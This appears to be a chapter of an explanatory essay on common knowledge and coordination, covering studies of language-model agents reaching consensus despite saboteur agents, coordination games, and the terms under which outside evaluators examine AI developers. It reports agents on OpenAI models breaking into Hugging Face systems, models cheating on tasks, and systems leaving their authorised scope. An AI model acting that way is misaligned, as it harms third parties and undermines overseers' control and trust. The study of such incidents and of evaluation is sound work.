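If all the agents are honest, they can solve this task with a simple rule: announce their starting numbers, then adopt the lowest. But the agents had not agreed on a rule. As in Sierra Miranda and Studer's example of two agents choosing a number, seeing all the numbers does not tell an agent which one the others will pick. Giving the agents a rule would make the test easier, but a real audit team could give its agents one.

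Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. A run can time out even when all the agents' numbers match, if too few agents vote to stop. The members of such a group would agree without believing that they did. Berdoz and colleagues count these runs as no consensus, along with runs in which the numbers never matched.

Mentioning saboteurs made agreement harder even though none were present, perhaps because the agents became less willing to trust each other's proposals. It was also harder for the agents to decide when to vote to stop, because the prompt asked whether the honest agents had reached consensus, and the agents could no longer assume that everyone was honest. The result resembles the muddy children's problem when Alice merely thinks that Bob may doubt Charlie's hearing. But the agents were not asked what they believed about each other,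 so the study cannot show that such doubts caused the delay.

Real saboteurs did more damage. Computer scientists call an agent that may behave in any way "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper about generals who may include traitors. Unlike the generals in the coordinated attack problem, agents in this setting can rely on their messages arriving but may not be able to trust the senders. Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, and even one made the success rate collapse. The saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and seldom led the group to a bad number. The experiments used only one sabotage strategy and two fairly small models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about larger systems.

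### Removing extreme proposals

A classical theorem gives the conditions under which agreement despite saboteurs is possible. If every agent can message every other, N agents can guarantee agreement with B Byzantine agents among them exactly when:

N ≥ 3B + 1

With 15 honest agents and B saboteurs, N is 15 + B, so the condition holds for up to seven saboteurs. But under the theorem, this means only that some procedure works, and language-model agents might follow a different one.

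Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested this with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The honest agents often failed to agree even when the theorem says agreement is achievable. Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter, which removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before an honest agent sees them. Suppose B is 2 and the proposals are:

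1, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23, 49

The filter removes 1, 20, 23 and 49, leaving the agent with 21, 21 and 22. With four saboteurs and the model's usual randomness setting, the honest agents agreed in 3 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it.

The filter also helped groups without saboteurs. In another test, it always removed the six lowest and six highest proposals, and these groups agreed in all 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 without the filter. Only about three of the 15 proposals remained, all near the middle, so every agent saw almost the same few numbers. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from honest agents having something obvious to agree on.

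These success rates are not comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, because Anand and Pappas count any shared number as a success, whether or not an honest agent started with it. They also instructed their saboteurs to push towards very high or low numbers, which are the numbers the filter removes. They point out that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest agents' range.

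An audit team would have another reason to be cautious about the filter. Suppose A has read an incriminating log and gives r a probability of 0.9, while everyone else has read only a clean summary and gives it 0.1. The filter would remove A's estimate because it is the highest, so the team would reach agreement by discarding the one opinion based on decisive evidence. By contrast, groups score higher on HiddenBench when they share such evidence.

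### Checking answers instead of confidence

Agents can also choose whom to trust by looking at each other's reasoning. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this on maths and commonsense questions. Each group had four stronger agents, two weaker ones, and a saboteur that always claimed complete confidence. In an earlier method, agents weigh answers by the confidence their senders report. In the new method, each agent scores the others' answers itself, drops some of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

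| Questions | How agents judge answers | Stronger agents' accuracy before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Sender's stated confidence | 81% | 50% |
| Maths | Receiver's own score | 81% | 78% |
| Commonsense | Sender's stated confidence | 85% | 17% |
| Commonsense | Receiver's own score | 83% | 82% |

These figures are for groups in which all agents could message each other. The new method protected the stronger agents from the saboteur, but they were no more accurate after discussion than before. The weaker agents improved a little, from 26% to 34% in maths and from 77% to 80% on commonsense questions.

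Lee and colleagues used 100 maths problems and 30 commonsense questions, all with answers that an agent could check by reasoning. A can't check the claim r by reasoning alone, because r depends on what the system did. If B only reports that r is true, A has nothing to score. B would also have to send the log entries, and A would need a way to tell whether they were genuine.

### When the group hears the wrong choice

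In the studies of numbers, agents choose what to say, even if some of them lie. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose choices change before anyone else sees them. The agents play a Stag Hunt, in which Stag pays 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always pays 2. This is much like the pause game with a gain of 2 and a loss of 2, except that success does not always require everyone to join.

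The agents choose in turn, and each reads the earlier choices and the reasons given for them. The simulation reverses some agents' choices, and the same model writes a new reason to fit each reversed choice. The other agents do not know about the change. The reversed choice also determines whether the hunt succeeds.

In groups of five that needed three Stags, the researchers calculated success from the original choices as well as from the reversed ones:

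| Agents whose choices the simulation reversed | Success based on original choices | Success based on reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

The actual success rate nearly collapsed, mostly as a direct effect of reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulation reverses four choices, only one Stag remains and the hunt fails. An observer who saw only the outcomes might wrongly conclude that the agents had stopped trusting each other. The honest agents also chose Stag less often as the simulation reversed more choices, but this decline was much more gradual.

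The agents' choices largely followed the announcements they had heard. A simple rule treats the share of announced choices that were Stag as the chance that any other player will choose Stag, then picks the action with the higher expected payoff. It matched 82.9% of the choices that honest agents made after hearing at least one announcement. Two rules of greater complexity did only slightly better, at 84.6% and 85.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the seven models, all three rules matched only about 62%.

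This might mean that most of the agents estimate what others will do and act on the estimate, though an agent that simply copied the majority would often make the same choices. Liu and colleagues stress that their rules describe the agents' behaviour and do not identify their beliefs. They also had no matching runs without reversed choices for groups of five, and their method changed the messages and the actions together. To isolate the effect of misinformation, they suggest giving agents false messages while leaving the real actions unchanged.

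### Matching a partner without talking

Experiments can come closer to agents' beliefs about each other by preventing communication, so that agents who must match each other's answers have to guess what the other will say. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

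| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were better than people at matching, but mainly because they tended to give the same answers even without being told to match. The instruction to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies of the same model, by 16 for different models and by 17 for people. The models' similarity became a disadvantage when the task was to give different answers.

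However, the models did adapt to the task. When they could name any positive number, only 5.8% of their answers were 1, compared with 78.8% when they had to match a partner's answer. Many seem to have picked 1 because it would stand out to both players, as people do when they choose an obvious meeting place.

The researchers also varied what the models knew about their partner. The original instructions said that the partner was another language model. In further runs, they said that it was an identical copy or another person. This clearly changed the models' written reasoning. They mentioned copies when they had been told about a copy, and people when they had been told about a person. But it had little effect on their answers:

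| Information about the partner | Change in agreement when trying to match | Change in agreement when trying to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Another person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

None of these average effects is statistically significant. However, models that did not write out long reasoning before answering became significantly better at differing when they learned that they faced a copy of themselves.

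Ideally, learning that it is dealing with a copy of itself should make a big difference to how a model chooses. Two identical programs that receive the same prompt and use no randomness will always give the same answer. This makes matching easy, but copies that need to differ must choose at random. The models could do this better than their results suggest. When Ballestero and colleagues told each model to list 100 answers and pick one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time instead of 27%.

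If A and B are copies of one model and both conclude that r is true, they may agree because of a shared habit, even if neither has considered what the other thinks. A reviewer should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions or as evidence of common belief. The reviewer also shouldn't rely too much on A's statement that "B will reach the same conclusion", since in this experiment the models' written statements about their partners changed much more than their actions did.

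### How many steps ahead agents reason

Under certain assumptions, some games show how many layers of belief a player takes into account. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and a group of such players might average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and picks about 22, and a level-3 player picks about 15. If it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, everyone picks 0.

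People's first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, which fits about one step of reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18, which falls between two and three steps. But a low guess does not prove deeper reasoning, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the game, or the model may predict that its opponents have read about it.

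Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of settings. They included the beauty contest and a game in which four players can put tokens into a shared pot. Each player gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size.

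The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not stop contributing in the last round, when others could no longer respond. Teo concludes that a model recalls a level of reasoning that suits the type of game, rather than working out its move from the particular situation or updating its beliefs as the game continues.

Steady contributions alone aren't enough to support this conclusion. If four identical agents all keep contributing, none of them sees evidence that should change its beliefs about the others. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which models defected in the last round. That benchmark covered 25 models, while Teo's study is a working draft about one older model family, so the lack of last-round defection may not be typical of language models.

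How deeply agents reason could affect whether they pause together. In the email game, agents that reason only two or three steps ahead might pause after enough confirmations, although perfect reasoners never would.

### Asking agents what others believe

An experiment could also ask agents about each other's beliefs, as Tianqi Song and three colleagues propose in *Who Knows Who Knows?* (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The agents would explore a simple grid world, work out the colour of a key, and unlock a door at the same time. After each message, every agent would record what it believes and what it thinks the others believe.

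The proposal counts a group as having approximate common knowledge of the colour when three conditions hold:

1. The agents' beliefs about the colour agree, and so do their beliefs about each other's beliefs.
2. The agents tell each other that they know what the others know.
3. No agent changes its beliefs about the colour for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues propose comparing agents who chat freely with agents who must state their own beliefs, and with agents who must also state what others believe. They expect the last group to do best, with at least 90% agreement in beliefs, but the paper reports no results.

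Recording beliefs separately from actions would improve on experiments that measure only whether outputs match. But the proposed conditions cover only the first two levels of belief, and the third can fail even when those hold, as in the example where a colleague may have told D that A read the log. Some agents are also prompted to write the acknowledgements that the experiment counts, so an agent could write "I know that you know" only because it was prompted to.

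The setting has two other problems. All the agents see one shared transcript, so every message is close to a public event, and the acknowledgements may add little. The team may try the door only after meeting all three conditions, so the experiment would not show whether groups that fail them could unlock it just as well. Song and colleagues plan to study unreliable communication later, which would help with the first problem.

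A stricter experiment would keep D's evidence about r the same and vary only what D knows about A. D would learn that A had read the log in some runs and learn nothing about A in others. If D paused more often when it knew A had read the log, D's decision would depend on what D thought A believed. To test the next level, researchers would tell D in every run that A had read the log. In some runs they would also tell A that D knew this, and D would know whether they had. If the payoff for pausing alone were low enough, a change in D's choices would be evidence that D took A's beliefs about D into account. Researchers could make the same comparison with agents that had never written about each other's beliefs.

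## What developers and auditors share about a system

In most of the examples so far, D, A and B saw the same test result, meant the same thing by r and could hear a report together. Developers and outside evaluators rarely had all three of these in 2025 and 2026, as five cases show.

| Assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The examiners see the same evidence | Terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Each evaluator sees a different part of a developer's work |
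| They judge the same claim | Estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, November 2026 | The answer depends on which models count |
| Findings reach everyone in time | The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Investigators received fuller records only on their last visit |
| Reports and letters are public events | The August reports on that incident, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Everyone can see the text, but not the evidence or intentions behind it |
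| The examiners have comparable priors | A survey of AI experts, 2025 | Experts hold two clusters of opposing beliefs |

### What evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators, which gave them little room to compare findings. Evaluators needed written approval before they published research. Anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and in one excerpt so did the terms of the contract. If two evaluators had both signed such terms, neither could tell the other what it had found in an unreleased system, or what OpenAI had let it see, unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators did publish their results.

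In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to be more open with evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can follow a model through its training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

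The companies took longer to agree on terms. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection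 from retaliation.

Anthropic reached an agreement in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes its terms and those of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By December, the main terms were:

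| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions that METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
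| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the company's monitoring | Findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Findings, with confidential information redacted |
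| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.)

Auditors who run different tests are less likely to make the same mistake, but Apollo cannot infer from its own material what METR has seen or concluded. METR works with both developers, yet it cannot simply combine what it learns from them. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that an information barrier separates METR's team at Anthropic even from their METR colleagues.

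OpenAI's terms also limit what evaluators can learn from its staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems fair, because Apollo's evaluators face a restriction on talking to staff that few employees face.

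Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers could then have common belief that Apollo was withholding something, without knowing whether it was good or bad news. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. This right at least stops readers from taking silence as a sign that Apollo found nothing.

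### Whether they judge the same claim

Two examiners can read the same records and answer different questions. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored cheating.

A model's success rate can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the scorer excludes the attempts that involved cheating. If A announces 50% and B announces 70%, they may seem to disagree about the model even though they differ only in how they score cheating.

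Anthropic's rate of progress is a larger example. Researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

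He also explains that the answer depends on which models one includes. Someone who looks only at released models could argue that the rate has not changed, apart from a jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Including recent internal models makes that hard to defend and raises one estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. An outsider and an Anthropic employee who disagreed about "the rate of progress" might have different models in mind.

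People who agree on the rate may still disagree about its significance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but said the company would report separately on its status under the policy. So METR and Anthropic could have common belief that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but not that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

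The claim r has the same weakness. D may think the system is authorised to use any account it can open, while A thinks it needs permission for each one. They could then agree on everything the system did but disagree about whether r is true.

### When findings reach the others

The developer is often the first to learn of an incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the revelations about Hugging Face led to a wave of admissions about similar behaviour, including the hacking of an Australian government website. If a developer waits weeks to tell anyone about such an incident, auditors who rely on the public record may meanwhile hold a false common belief that nothing has happened.

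Investigators can face delays even inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but ended up spending six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

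Developers and evaluators also disagree about how soon to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles include time to fix problems before publication. In October, METR asked developers to allow timely publication. A delay makes sense if publishing a flaw would help attackers, but until the delay ends, D and A may share a belief that B knows nothing about.

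A fixed, public time limit would reduce this problem. Suppose everyone knows that A publishes each serious finding exactly 30 days after reporting it to D. If nothing has appeared by 1 December, B can infer that A had reported nothing serious by 1 November. B cannot infer this if D can extend the delay without telling anyone.

Faster development also makes findings go out of date sooner. If models now improve twice as fast, a three-month-old report is about as far behind as a six-month-old report used to be.

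### Reports and signatures as public events

OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, the same day METR and Redwood published their findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reports found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The reports were public and widely discussed, so people who work on AI safety can reasonably assume their colleagues know about them. This comes close to meeting Lewis's conditions for common knowledge.

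The agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because METR and Redwood depended on transcripts from OpenAI, and anything missing from those transcripts could be missing from both accounts. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said the process removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

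The investigators also disclosed that, because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR and Redwood also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Readers who know this may take a mild sentence to mean something more serious than other readers would, so the same words can leave the two groups with different beliefs.

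An open letter is also public, but it reveals less about its signatories. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) links to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter when describing a growing belief that the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Signing such a letter shows the other signatories that a person is willing to endorse its text in public, but not how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is, how much they would give up to prevent one, or whether they would slow down if others did not.

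The time of signing may reveal a little more, because someone who signs first does not know who will follow, so they take a greater risk of standing alone than someone who joins hundreds of colleagues. For a joint pause, the most useful statement to sign would be a conditional promise, such as "we will pause if these named companies do". Each company could then see that the others were willing to pause, and on what terms.

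In September 2026, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reports that the one-page accord included independent evaluation but did not explain how evaluators should work. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the accord when they announced their programmes, but METR has far broader access at one company than at the other. The signatories could have common belief that they all promised independent evaluation without any shared understanding of what that involves.

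### Whether experts start from similar beliefs

Examiners could interpret each other's conclusions more easily if they shared priors, but AI experts' priors appear to differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning. They rated statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

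| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

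Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a tool its users can control, think the risks are overstated and want AGI sooner. People in the second want more caution and expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, most respondents in each of the three groups surveyed seem to think that technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

The least worried people also knew least about AI safety research. This might mean the two clusters have different information, and that sharing evidence could bring them closer. But people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to read about its dangers, so the link does not show that reading would change the sceptics' minds.

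The sample is too small and selective to show how common each view is. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, and their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation. The share who had heard of it is 21% in the summary, but a table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

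METR's report on Anthropic led many readers to expect faster progress, Mowshowitz writes, but it changed his own view only slightly because he had already expected something similar. People who weigh evidence in the same way can still change their minds by different amounts. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if progress has doubled as if it has not. A reader who thought the probability of doubling was 0.2 should move to 0.5, while one who started at 0.8 should move only to about 0.94. The two readers would be closer than before but would still disagree.

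### Transparency or confidentiality

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks developers' current claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should first produce more evidence. She gives three reasons to make it public:

1. Companies could learn how their competitors handle risks in enough detail to try the same methods. Social and legal obstacles make it hard to share such details privately.
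2. Outside scientists could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but would gain much less than company employees from faster development.
3. Other researchers could judge whether the evaluators had done good work.

Cotra calls the first benefit "common knowledge between companies". Publication could produce something close to it, because each company would know that its competitors could read the same report.

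Developers give several reasons for keeping evidence confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report by arguing that publishing exactly what drives Anthropic's progress could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

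McCandlish's argument for withholding evidence is persuasive when the evidence is about how to build better models faster. It is a much weaker reason to hide how often a system leaves its authorised scope, unless that evidence also reveals how the system works. Developers have a commercial reason to redact both kinds of evidence, so readers cannot tell from a redaction alone which motive was stronger.

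METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions that experts who saw the evidence could not agree on.

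Developer D and auditors A and B can reach common belief without publication. D could show both auditors the same file and let them discuss it in one room. This would protect most trade secrets and give each auditor a chance to find mistakes in the other's reading. But D would have to trust two outside organisations instead of one, and the public would still have to take their word for it.

### How companies respond to findings

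Auditors may also need to know what the developer did about a finding. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how developers responded to findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. They classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

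No specific and proportionate response could be found for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

A company may fix a problem without announcing it, so these figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. But an unannounced fix leaves auditors uncertain. Suppose A reports that the system can leave its scope, and D corrects this without telling anyone. A may continue to believe r while B assumes that D has fixed the problem, and only D knows that r is now false.

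Companies can choose to document how they respond to outside advice. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to review how it had tested their worst-case risks. It then published which of the experts' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a reply puts A in a much better position, even if D rejects the advice, because A and B can both see what D decided.

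### Whether common belief in the danger would bring a slowdown

Some people hope that common belief in the dangers of AI would slow its development even without laws. They argue that companies race partly because each expects the others to, and that this expectation is self-fulfilling. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what would stop Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing to a joint pause, since all four say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed, including China's leader, and work out how to verify a pause.

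Whether this would work depends on what a company prefers when it is sure the others will pause. In the pause game, it prefers to pause too, but a company might prefer to continue and take the lead. The table shows both cases, with a payoff of 3 for taking the lead as an example.

| The company's choice | Others pause | Others continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | −9 |
| Continue, in the pause game | 0 | 0 |
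| Continue, if it can take the lead | 3 | 0 |

If the company can take the lead, it does better by continuing whether or not the others pause, so it would not pause even if everyone's plans were common knowledge. Common belief in the danger helps only if the danger makes a lead worth less to each company than a joint pause. In this example, the value of a lead would have to fall from 3 to below 1.

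People who blame incentives think companies are in the second position. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope for very high valuations when they sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to stay ahead. Others blame differences in judgement. If 43% of experts think the risks are overstated, as in Field's survey, there is not even mutual belief in the danger. The leaders Grace names may share that belief but still disagree about how long a pause should last or whether it would simply help less careful developers.

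The events of autumn 2026 give each side some support. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, so worry about the risks affected their decisions. But each slowed its own training, which is easier than a joint pause. Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, and less than two months later METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's call, so the report does not show that Anthropic ignored it.

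Grace is right that "it's an arms race" is too quick an explanation, since a few people have a lot of influence over what happens. But to pause together, companies need common belief in each other's willingness to pause, and warnings about the danger do not provide that. With six companies and the pause game's threshold of 0.9, each company would have to be about 98% sure that each of the other five would pause, if their decisions were independent.

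Embedded evaluators could help provide this confidence by confirming that a company had paused, but only if they could see enough of its work. METR could probably tell whether Anthropic had stopped training new models, and Anthropic could not veto a report on this. At OpenAI, METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run, so METR could confirm only that this run had stopped, and Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI about the rest of its training.
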